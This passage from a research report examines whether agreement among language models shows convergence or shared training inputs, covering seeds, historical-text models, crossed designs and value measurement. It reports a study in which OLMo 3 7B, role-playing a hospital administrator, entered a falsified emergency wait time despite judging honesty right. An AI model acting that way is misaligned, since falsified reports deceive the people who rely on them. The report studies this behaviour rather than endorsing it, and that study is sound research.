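The sum is over every possible next token *s*. Suppose one model gives "mat" and "floor" a probability of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. It would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities.

The seeds didn't simply grow more alike during training:

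| Training step | What the models do | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Give every token about the same probability | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Learn how common each token is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Begin to use the preceding words | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Use context better | Falls slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the seeds were moving apart. Models can therefore become more accurate and less alike at the same time, which counts against any argument that improvement alone brings convergence.

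By the end of training, models trained from different seeds made similar predictions for common tokens and grammatical words such as "the". Their predictions differed more for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they were further apart than at the start of training. The untrained models were alike only because they spread their probability almost evenly, so the later divergence means that the models learned different things about rare tokens.

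*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that, at the largest size, seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the rest after sudden jumps in their loss, and excluded both from one of its comparisons. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 among their five seeds, so it is in four of the ten possible pairs. Their figures for the largest model therefore probably overstate the usual difference between seeds. Correcting this would strengthen their finding that larger models end up more alike.

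The largest model in that study has only 410 million weights. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained variants of a model four times that size, changing only the starting weights, the order of the data or the subset of data used. The variants' outputs differed but became more similar during training. The conference abstract doesn't include the size of either effect.

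Two models trained on the same text from different random seeds can serve as the same-text controls recommended earlier for lineage tests. For text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, whose wrong answers almost always matched, the relevant comparison is how often two seeds of one model choose the same wrong option. If two seeds matched only 75% of the time, shared training text alone would poorly explain the higher match between text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, and shared weights or distillation would become more likely.

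### Models that have read only old text

Both halves of a split web dataset still consist of web writing, so a stronger test needs text from another population. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Text is the main planned difference between the two models, so the pair is well suited to testing whether agreement depends on shared training data.

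So far, researchers have mostly tested what such models can do:

- Levine and colleagues found that talkie and its twin did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Talkie knew less, but about half of the gap in average scores disappeared after the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.
- Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913. Descriptions of historical events surprised it more if the events happened after 1913.
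- Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested talkie and its twin on questions with answers taken from texts published between 1831 and 1930. When the models had to complete a passage by choosing the most probable option, talkie's base model was right 39.5% of the time and the twin 18.2%.
- *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) asked 240 people to predict how either talkie or a modern model would continue a sentence.

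These results show that the old text changed the models, but not how often talkie and its twin make the same mistakes or treat the same ideas as similar. Those comparisons would be more informative here. If the two base models share an error about animals or tools, modern web pages and chatbot text aren't needed to explain it. If only the twin makes the error, the web is the most likely source. For example, British wartime propaganda in the 1940s popularised the claim that carrots help people see in the dark, so a model trained on older text is much less likely to repeat it.

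Researchers could also give talkie the metaphor prompts suggested earlier for Pythia. If it compares time to a thief, as OLMo and Qwen did, then a model can learn the comparison without training on chatbot text. The models could still have learned it from a common source. "Procrastination is the thief of time," a line from an eighteenth-century poem, appears both in old books and on the modern web, so old text isn't completely separate from modern text.

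Disagreement between talkie and its twin would be harder to interpret, because it might come from transcription errors in talkie's training text. Most of that text was transcribed by machine from scanned pages. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Training a second twin on web text with similar errors added would separate the effect of the errors from the effect of what the texts say.

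The wording of the questions also affects the comparison. Luo and colleagues took a test of everyday reasoning, kept the questions that didn't depend on modern knowledge, and had Claude rewrite them in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. An investigator who used only modern English would probably underestimate how much the models agree, so asking each question in both styles would be better.

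Modern text also leaks into the training data of historical models. Talkie picked up information about the division of Germany after the Second World War, and TypewriterLM gave an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that answer to a publication that began before 1913 and continued for decades, which library records listed under its first year. A few such documents won't explain broad agreement, but they could explain agreement on one fact. Two historical models can also share documents. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from a collection of books at Harvard Library, and talkie's developers drew on the work of the group that released that collection.

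### How post-training brings the present back in

A historical model needs post-training before it can hold a conversation, and this can undo much of the separation. Levine and colleagues were careful at first, using questions and answers built from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers in preference training, and lastly fine-tuned talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller talkie wrote in lists, like a modern assistant. If the finished talkie agrees with Claude, the agreement may come from Claude's part in its training.

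Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring every answer in their fine-tuning data to use only words from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of grammatical words. The modern influence is much weaker but still present, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers and an AI judge helped choose which examples to keep. The experiments on hidden preferences showed that a model can pass on a tendency just by selecting another model's training data. Comparisons between historical and modern models should therefore start with the base models.

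Two models can both write unconvincing historical prose without having converged on the same style. Underwood and colleagues scored how well models' writing passed for authentic historical prose, on a scale where real passages would score about 100. Talkie's base model scored 32.6, not far above GPT-6 Astra's 23.7, and the paper concludes that "no model fully escapes a shared LLM style". But a low score means only that a text differs from real historical prose. Talkie's writing might differ because it rambles or contains transcription errors, and GPT-6 Astra's because it exaggerates the period style. To show that they share a style, the researchers would have to compare the two models' writing with each other.

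### Crossing starting weights, text and post-training

Released models usually differ in several ways at once. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared how 67 models distribute their attention over the words of a document. The average correlation between one model's pattern and the consensus of the others was 0.87 for the same document and 0.02 for a different one. Models were most alike when one had been trained from the other and least alike when they were unrelated. But related models usually share weights, training text and design, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most.

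A *crossed design* solves this by training every combination. Researchers train four base models from two sets of starting weights and two collections of text. They then apply two kinds of post-training separately to each base model, which produces eight assistants and 28 pairs. The text in each collection stays in a fixed order, so two models with the same starting weights and the same text are the same base model.

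These invented results show how often two assistants use the same metaphor and, when both get an obscure question wrong, how often they give the same wrong answer. The last row shows the results for a single assistant asked twice.

| Starting weights | Text | Post-training | Same metaphor | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | Different | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Same | Different | Different | 0.31 | 0.11 |
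| Different | Same | Different | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Same | Same | Different | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Different | Different | Same | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Same | Different | Same | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Different | Same | Same | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Same | Same | Same | 0.72 | 0.85 |

In this example, agreement on wrong answers depends mostly on the training text. With different starting weights and post-training, sharing the text raises agreement from 0.10 to 0.45. Sharing the starting weights as well raises it to 0.75, because the two assistants then have the same base model, including whatever it learned by accident. When the texts differ, sharing the starting weights makes almost no difference (0.10 against 0.11). Sharing post-training adds only about 0.02.

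**Metaphors** depend more on post-training. Sharing it raises agreement from 0.30 to 0.50 even when the texts differ. It also has a larger effect when the models share their text. If *A* is the agreement between assistants with different starting weights, the size of this interaction is

$$(A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{text only}}) - (A_{\text{post-training only}} - A_{\text{neither}})$$

which is (0.68 − 0.40) − (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.08. A positive result is what one would expect if similar post-training sharpens a slight preference that both models picked up from the same text. It also means that there is no single answer to how much agreement the text causes. Sharing the text adds 0.10 when post-training differs and 0.18 when it is the same.

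The first row is the best place to look for convergence, but not all of its 0.30 is evidence of it. Part may be chance, which a shuffled baseline would show, and part may come from the models' shared architecture. Most importantly, it matters how different the two collections of text are. Habits of web writing could produce the whole 0.30 if the collections are two halves of the web, but they are a much weaker explanation if one is the web and the other is text from before 1931.

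Eight assistants are too few for precise estimates, since all 28 pairs come from four base models. Researchers should repeat the design with several sets of starting weights and more than two collections of text. They should also treat each training run, not each pair, as one observation.

Outsiders don't have to train everything themselves. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) lists three public model families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, that include models that differ only in seed. DataDecide, which supplied the OLMo models Tang and colleagues used to study hidden preferences, also includes models trained on two different collections, C4 and Dolma, although both draw on Common Crawl. Adding two kinds of post-training would complete the design for small models.

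### Seeds that don't match their labels

A crossed design works only if the models differ in the way their labels say. Tang and colleagues found that some PolyPythia models with 160 million weights do not. Three of them, labelled "weight-seed", should have the original Pythia model's document order but different starting weights. Their first saved copies do have different weights, but in the next copies, saved one training step later, the weights match the original model's exactly.

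The likely cause is that something reset the weights after the first step but kept the optimiser's record of that step. That record slightly disturbed later training, and by the end the three models were about as far from the original as models that had read the documents in a different order. The finished models therefore look like separate runs, but they began from the same weights, so they are not evidence that agreement survives a change of starting weights.

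The "data-seed" models share the original model's starting weights, as labeled, but they were trained on documents in a different order from the fully reseeded models with the same numbers. Pairing the two kinds by number to vary only the starting weights would therefore vary the document order too.

The fault may already have affected published results. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared PolyPythia models that supposedly differed only in starting weights with others that differed only in document order, and suggested that document order may matter somewhat more than starting weights. If it used the faulty weight-seed models, that comparison never tested different starting weights. Fehlauer and colleagues used the fully reseeded models. Tang and colleagues checked three of these at the 160-million-parameter size and confirmed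 that their starting weights differ.

Retraining the faulty models doesn't fully solve the problem, because newer software and different hardware can also change the result. Tang and colleagues therefore also retrained the original model so that they could compare it fairly with the new ones. Anyone planning to use a public family of models should first compare the weights in its earliest saved copies. If those aren't available, the reordering test for shared weights should reveal whether the finished models had a common starting point.

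## Testing claims that models share values

Researchers usually measure a model's values by repeatedly asking it to choose between outcomes and looking for a pattern in its choices. If two models show the same pattern, they may have the same values, or they may have learned the same answers from a shared input. Outsiders can run most of these tests on closed models because the tests need only the models' answers.

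### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, from a set of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because a model's choice can change from one query to the next.

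They then gave each outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. If two outcomes have average utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ and variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, the strength of the model's preference for the first is

$$d = \frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}$$

The probability that the model chooses the first outcome is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. A computer searches for the utilities that best reproduce the model's choices.

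Suppose two models choose between a cure for Alzheimer's disease, $100 and a pet parrot:

| Choice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cure over $100 | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Cure over parrot | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| $100 over parrot | 69.1% | 30.9% |

If every variance is 0.5, the square root is 1, and A's choices fit utilities of 2.5 for the cure, 0.5 for the money and 0 for the parrot. B's choices fit 2.5, 0 and 0.5. Only the differences between utilities matter, so the investigator can subtract the average, which is 1 for both models. That leaves (1.5, −0.5, −1) for A and (1.5, −1, −0.5) for B. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 3.25/3.5 ≈ 0.93.

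The models have a similarity score of 0.93 because both would rather cure a disease than own a parrot, even though they disagree about the only choice that is a matter of taste. If the cure is left out of the comparison, their score is −1, the lowest possible. A high similarity over a varied list of outcomes may therefore reflect a few preferences that almost everyone has.

### Similar utilities and similar profiles

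Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more similar as the models scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They call this utility convergence and suggest that the likely cause is "extensive pre-training on overlapping data". If they are right, the similarity comes from shared training data and isn't genuine convergence. They didn't vary the training data, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

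Some of the rise may come from the measurement. Weak models choose less consistently, which adds noise to their utilities and makes them look less alike than they are. The usual approximation is

$$\text{observed similarity} \approx \text{true similarity} \times \sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

where *R* is a model's reliability, the correlation between two separate measurements of its utilities. Suppose all models had identical preferences. Two weak models with a reliability of 0.5 would still score only 0.5, while two strong ones with a reliability of 0.95 would score 0.95. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models had fewer circular preferences (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*), so reliability probably did rise with capability. An investigator can correct for this by measuring every model twice and dividing the observed similarity by the square-root term.

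In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 44 models using questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums. GPT-4o wrote five answers to each of 104 questions. On average, 46 people rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts. These people also completed a standard questionnaire on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. An answer became a test item for a value, such as benevolence, if people who held that value more strongly tended to rate the answer higher. The models then rated the same answers.

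Most models had similar profiles, scoring high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Han and colleagues think this is probably because developers use post-training to get assistants to follow instructions and behave safely. The other team attributes the similarity to pretraining, and neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

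*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a very different profile. It presented 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, each with two options, to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o had labelled the main value behind each option. All three models chose options labelled "Benevolence & Connection" least often when these competed with other values. The caring option in a Reddit dilemma may often mean staying in an unhappy relationship, so the models could value kindness and still advise against it. The models agreed with each other in both studies, but the value they appeared to share depended on the test.

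### How models can agree without sharing values

Competence may explain the most striking agreement. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts into 15,000 four-option questions, with each option expressing a different Schwartz value. They calculated how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

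But the average human profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the options, and an action written to express power may be worse advice than one written to express benevolence, in which case any sensible adviser would avoid it. The correlation also compares only ten overall percentages, so two models could have a correlation of 1.00 and still choose differently in many dilemmas.

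The contrast with individual people is partly due to sample size. Each person answered about 107 questions, so the estimate for a value that someone would choose 10% of the time has a random error of about 3 percentage points. Most of the models answered 75,000 questions, which reduces the error to about 0.1 points. A fairer comparison would give each model the same questions as one of the participants.

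Refusals can also inflate agreement. Suppose two models refuse the same 60 dilemmas out of 100 and choose at random between two options on the rest. If refusals count as matching answers, the models agree on about 80 dilemmas, even though their choices match only by chance. A refusal may also come from a separate safety filter instead of the model. Investigators should report refusals separately and calculate agreement on the questions that both models answered.

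Answer order can create false agreement here, as it can on multiple-choice tests. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models and found that several strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position. When they excluded models that would choose the favoured position at least 76% of the time between equally attractive options, only 14 remained in one of their analyses. Asking each question in both orders prevents this bias from looking like a preference, but it makes a biased model look indifferent. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of their options, about 92.5% of choices stayed the same, so order can't explain most of their result.

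### Shared inputs that affect values

Even real agreement about values may come from inputs that developers share. The largest is probably human moral writing, which includes religious texts, philosophy, advice columns and millions of online arguments about who behaved badly. This overlap is a particular problem for tests built from Reddit posts, because a model may have trained on the original post and its replies. Huang and colleagues drew some of their dilemmas from a forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, so a model could give the popular verdict from memory.

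Developers also write similar rules for their assistants. OpenAI publishes a detailed specification of how its models should behave, which rival developers can read. Anthropic has published a constitution, a list of principles that draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. If two companies both train their models to be honest and to avoid taking sides in elections, their models' agreement on those points shows only that the training worked.

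No set of rules covers every case, so the people who rate answers must use judgement. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that conflicting or vague principles give annotators and training algorithms a lot of discretion. Two companies that hire the same data vendor could therefore give their models the same unwritten preferences. Sharing an AI judge could also do this, because AI judges have the same discretion.

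Models can also come to share values by training on assistant dialogue written by other models, which contains examples of how an assistant talks about right and wrong. A teacher model can even pass on preferences that its text never mentions, most easily to a student with the same base model. Outsiders can read the published rules, but they need developers to disclose which vendors, judges and teacher models were used.

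Similar utilities are therefore not enough to show that models have converged on values. Each model's values must be stable, and the models must agree on choices that rules and common opinion leave open. The agreement should appear in base models and persist across languages, periods and kinds of post-training. The models' actions must also match the values they state.

### Stability within each model

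Models choose consistently when the format stays the same. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences also survive a change of task. It placed the same choices inside four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script) and compared these with a neutral version that had only the question. The five models tested could reason briefly before choosing, and made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

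One experiment repeated the utility method in five contexts, with 50 outcomes involving human life, money, animals, world events, AI systems' access to resources and the model's own survival. The overall order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes ranked significantly differently in at least one of the ten pairs of contexts, and 21.9% did in any given pair. Within the human-life category, which covers deaths in different regions of the world, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71.

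Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings varied widely with the writing context. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three contexts.

The study also compared the ratio of two outcomes' utilities across contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Random error accounts for some of this, because the largest and smallest of five noisy measurements would differ even if the true ratio stayed the same. The ratios also become unstable when a utility is close to zero. Between two contexts, the ratios differed by a factor of 1.55 on average. These ratios are different from the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*, which estimate how many lives in one country a model would trade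 for one in another.

A second experiment had better controls. The models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the sampling temperature. So the context effect is larger than ordinary prompt sensitivity, at least for that model.

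All five models moved in the same direction in some contexts. Relative to its own average, each model ranked countries of the Global South higher in vlog scripts and those of the Global North higher in the neutral version. The models may have learned similar links between types of writing and the opinions that usually appear in them. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the context effects originate in pretraining. This agreement is about what fits a genre, so it is not evidence of a single set of values.

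Investigators should compare how much a model's utilities change with the type of text and how much utilities differ between models. If moving from a news article to a Reddit post changes a model's utilities more than switching to another company's model does, the claim that the models share a stable set of values fails. Trhlik and colleagues have released the choices and fitted utilities, so outsiders can already make this comparison.

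### Agreement where the rules leave room

Agreement between models is weak evidence of convergence when the choice has an obvious answer or one that developers prescribe. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for harder cases by pairing values that can conflict. In one scenario, a user wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve a company's IT costs, with no caveats. The assistant cannot both follow the instruction and give the company's board an honest picture.

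The researchers gave such requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it) and scored the answers. The models disagreed widely on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

Many of the differences were between companies. In the scenarios with high disagreement, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini more often expressed emotional depth, and Grok and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. Zhang and colleagues say pretraining data, alignment data or the companies' rules could have caused these differences. They selected these scenarios because the models disagreed, so the results don't show how much models differ in ordinary use. Claude models also helped write the scenarios, and a Claude model scored every answer, which could have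 exaggerated the contrast with other companies' models.

Even within one company, written rules often failed to determine how models should respond. The researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five broke it or came close in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. In some of these cases, the specification's principles conflicted, so no answer could have satisfied all of them.

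Models also differ on classic moral dilemmas. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested models on 32 dilemmas about whether to harm somebody for a greater benefit to others, and found that they differed significantly in how strongly they endorsed the harm. Gemma 3 27B endorsed it more strongly than GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 or two Qwen models.

Models share some preferences that no published rule obviously requires. Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. Across ten types of question, the median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79. The models generally preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgements. Part of the agreement comes from one type of question that the researchers built from models' own free writing and that nearly every model ranked first. The reluctance to make ethical judgements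 could also come from training to avoid controversy.

A stronger test would use questions that published rules don't cover and on which people split about evenly. Two randomly chosen people would agree on about half of them, so two models that agreed on 90% would clearly have something in common. Agreement near 50% would refute the claim that the models converge on those questions. The split needs to be close to even because training can turn a 55% majority in human writing into an answer that every model gives.

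### Presence in base models

If finished assistants agree but their base models don't, similar post-training is a likely cause. Base models are harder to question because they may continue the text without choosing one of the options. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) therefore ended the prompt just before the option letter and compared the probabilities of the letters. The study treated a model as not responding to the question if the letters' combined probability was below 0.5.

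Changing the format can distort the results. When Reblitz-Richardson used this method on the finished OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 assistants without the chat format used in their post-training, one of the main measurements changed sign. Llama 3.1's assistant didn't show this reversal. Investigators should therefore test assistants in both formats before attributing a difference from the base model to post-training.

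The available evidence suggests that base models already differ in their values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which developers usually build from a base model and use to score answers during preference training. Reward models built on Llama had systematically different values from those built on Gemma. These differences remained when the researchers trained new reward models on the same preference data, and the differences matched those in the base models' own probabilities. This is evidence that pretraining on similar web text is not enough to produce the same values.

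Post-training doesn't necessarily remove such differences. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that it narrows the range of values a model expresses and shifts the centre of that range in a direction that depends on the model. Post-training can therefore make a model more consistent without making it more like other models.

None of these studies compared the utilities of many base models from different developers. If the base models agreed no more than a shuffled baseline, but the assistants built from them agreed closely, the result would refute the claim that pretraining produced the shared values. Agreement among base models would support the claim only if the models predate ChatGPT, since later ones may have learned an assistant's values from web pages.

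### Persistence across languages, periods and post-training

Huang and colleagues describe the match between American and Chinese models as "culturally invariant", but they tested all ten models on posts from the same largely English-language website. The developers also train their models on overlapping kinds of web text, so a company's nationality is a poor guide to its model's training data. Wang and colleagues also used only English, as did Trhlik and colleagues.

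Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages, and each model's preferences remained coherent. This tests whether a model's preferences stay consistent after translation, not whether models trained on different languages share preferences. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), cites multilingual studies in which models reproduced Western-centred norms from their training text. Such shared norms would look like convergence until someone tested a model trained on text from a different source.

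The most informative comparison would use models trained separately on different languages, with native speakers checking the translations. If the models' rankings differed in the same ways as the moral views of people who speak those languages, the values would be those of the people who wrote the training text, and the claim of convergence would fail. Models trained only on historical text allow the same test across time. A model trained on nothing written after 1930 might rank outcomes about empire or women's employment very differently from an otherwise identical model trained on modern text.

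Post-training is easier to vary than pretraining because researchers can start from the same open weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 share a base model, but Reblitz-Richardson found that they differ in whether they act on their own moral judgements. If models stop agreeing about values whenever the post-training recipe changes, the recipe explains their agreement.

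### Actions that match stated values

A model's answers to questions about values may not predict what it does. In Huang and colleagues' study, models' scores on a values questionnaire correlated with their choices in the dilemmas at only 0.32 on average. The figure for people was 0.41, so people were inconsistent too. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o-mini, asked about health in Nigeria, expressed a negative attitude towards social power but then selected an action that favoured it. In both studies, the model only had to pick an option, and it didn't carry anything out.

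Reblitz-Richardson measured the gap between models' judgments and their actions with 248 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, Dana, a hospital administrator, will lose her job unless the average emergency wait is below 30 minutes. The true figure is 38. In one version the model is asked what Dana should do, and in the other it plays Dana. OLMo 3 7B consistently judged that she should enter 38, but when it played Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

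OLMo 3 acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. Llama 3.1's assistant also did so, while Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-OSS-20B showed no detectable gap. The models are small, and they acted by replying with a single letter, without reasoning first. When OLMo 3 and Llama reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back towards their judgements. The results still show that models can agree about what is right and behave differently under pressure.

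Wang and colleagues came closer to testing real behaviour by making models begin the task they chose. For work tasks from different industries, the rank correlation between models was typically 0.5 to 0.6, below the 0.79 for questions, and for some pairs it was close to zero. When the researchers invited models to write anything they liked, an AI judge labelled 336 of 400 essays "contemplative". But when the models had free time with a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

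Preferences that fit a utility model well may also have little influence on behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred, and found no reliable effect. If models' stated values match closely but their actions don't, they share a way of talking about values, and the broader claim of convergence fails. Outsiders can test this by giving several assistants the same tools and a task in which acting on a stated value means giving something up.

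### Would agreement make the values right?

Agreement among models that learned from the same moral writing is weak evidence that their values are correct. Suppose the writing supports a moral view with probability 0.8 if the view is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, and every model repeats what the writing supports. One model's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2. Endorsements from five models still have a ratio of 2, because all five repeat the same source. Endorsements from five independent judges, each as reliable as the writing, would have a ratio of 2⁵ = 32.

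The writing that models are trained on may deserve some trust, since many people have thought carefully about how to live. But five models trained on European books from the 1700s would probably agree on views about slavery and the role of women that most people now reject. Training another fifty on the same books wouldn't make those views more likely to be right.

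## Combining the tests into a verdict

Each test rules out only some explanations for why two models agree, so an investigator has to run several and combine the results. The order below starts with tests that are easy to run and with those, such as the test for shared weights, that affect how to interpret the later ones.

| Step | Query access only | Open weights | Developer | What the result settles |
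|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there agreement to explain? | Turn web search off, repeat the questions, rotate any options, subtract chance agreement | The same, with identical sampling settings | The same, including unreleased versions | If agreement falls to the baseline, stop |
| 2. Common weights | Compare first tokens, using control models | Reordering test, then the robust test | Check training records, or let an auditor test the weights | After a clear match, stop unless the common ancestor lacks the habit. A negative result from queries rules out little |
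| 3. Training on outputs | Look for changes in style and optional choices since an earlier version | Measure the drop in loss on each possible teacher's text | Check access logs and which models wrote, filtered or scored the data | A positive result shows a link, but not its direction or whether it caused the habit. Only full records can rule a link out |
| 4. Shared documents | Ask about obscure or invented claims | Test whole datasets, or search public training text | Compare document codes with the other developer | Exposure makes a document a possible cause. With query access only, usually stop here |
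| 5. Similar post-training | Compare published rules | Compare base models and later checkpoints | Compare vendors, examples, judges and rules | If only the finished assistants agree, post-training is the likely cause |
| 6. Separate training | Question existing models trained on other sources | Train small models in a crossed design | Remove the suspected input and retrain | If agreement survives, that input wasn't necessary |

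Step 1 needs repeated answers because sampling settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In *DistDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fingerprinted models by embedding their answers. Lowering a model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved its fingerprint slightly further, on average, than switching to another model in the same family (distances of 0.975 and 0.943, where 1 means no overlap).

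The purpose of the investigation also determines when to stop. Someone who only wants to know how many independent opinions a panel of models provides can stop after step 1, because correlated errors reduce that number whatever causes them. Working out in advance what each possible result would mean also helps. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for experts in England and Wales, says that experts should warn the client that a test may not help if they expect a likelihood ratio near 1 from every possible result.

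### A worked case

Suppose assistants A and B come from rival companies that keep their weights private. When users ask for a packing list, both assistants usually end it with a ball of string. An investigator suspects that B was trained on A's outputs, but the companies may instead have trained their models separately on similar web text.

The string is the reason the investigator chose this pair, so it counts only towards the starting odds, which are 1 to 20 in favour of training on A's outputs. New prompts then produce three findings:

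| Finding | Probability if B trained on A's outputs | Probability if trained separately | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors attribute B's stories to A's developer | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| B's favourite words have moved towards A's | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| B repeats A's rare mistakes in geography | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |

If the findings are independent, the combined ratio is 8 × 6 × 5 = 240. The odds become 240 to 20, or 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92%.

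But the detectors and the word lists both measure style. A new data vendor whose writers sound like A could produce both findings without any text from A. The correct calculation for two related findings is

$$LR(F_1, F_2) = LR(F_1) \times \frac{P(F_2 \mid F_1, \text{trained on A})}{P(F_2 \mid F_1, \text{separate})}$$

Suppose detectors mistake some separately trained models for A, and half of those models also show the change in favourite words. Suppose also that 75% of the models that trained on A's outputs and that detectors attribute to A's developer show it. The word lists then contribute a factor of 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 instead of 6. The combined ratio falls to 8 × 1.5 × 5 = 60, and the odds fall to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. An investigator can estimate these probabilities by running both tests on models with known training histories and counting how often the two results occur together.

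Another possible explanation is that A and B both learned from a third model. Suppose this is initially as likely as B learning from A, and would produce all three findings with probability 0.12. That probability is 0.15 if B learned from A and 0.0025 if the models were trained separately. Multiplying by the starting weights of 1, 1 and 20 gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.05. The probability that the models are linked in one of these two ways is therefore 84%, but the probability that B learned from A is only 47%. The evidence for a link is fairly good, but it doesn't justify the accusation against B's developer.

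### Screening hundreds of pairs

A test that works well on one suspicious pair can produce mostly false matches when it is run on every pair in a large collection. Forty models make 780 pairs. Suppose eight of those pairs have a real link, and the test detects 90% of real links but wrongly flags 2% of the other pairs. It will flag about seven linked pairs and 15 unlinked ones, so about two-thirds of the matches will be false. Nikolić and colleagues point out that a false match can lead to legal action or make a developer withdraw and retrain a model.

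If each comparison has a false-positive rate *e*, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent comparisons is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, applied this to marks left by wire cutters. Examiners match a wire to a blade by sliding one along the other to find the best fit, so one examination involves many comparisons. If each comparison has a 2% error rate, the chance of a false match is 18.3% after ten comparisons and 86.7% after 100. Taking the best score over all pairs of layers in two networks creates the same problem.

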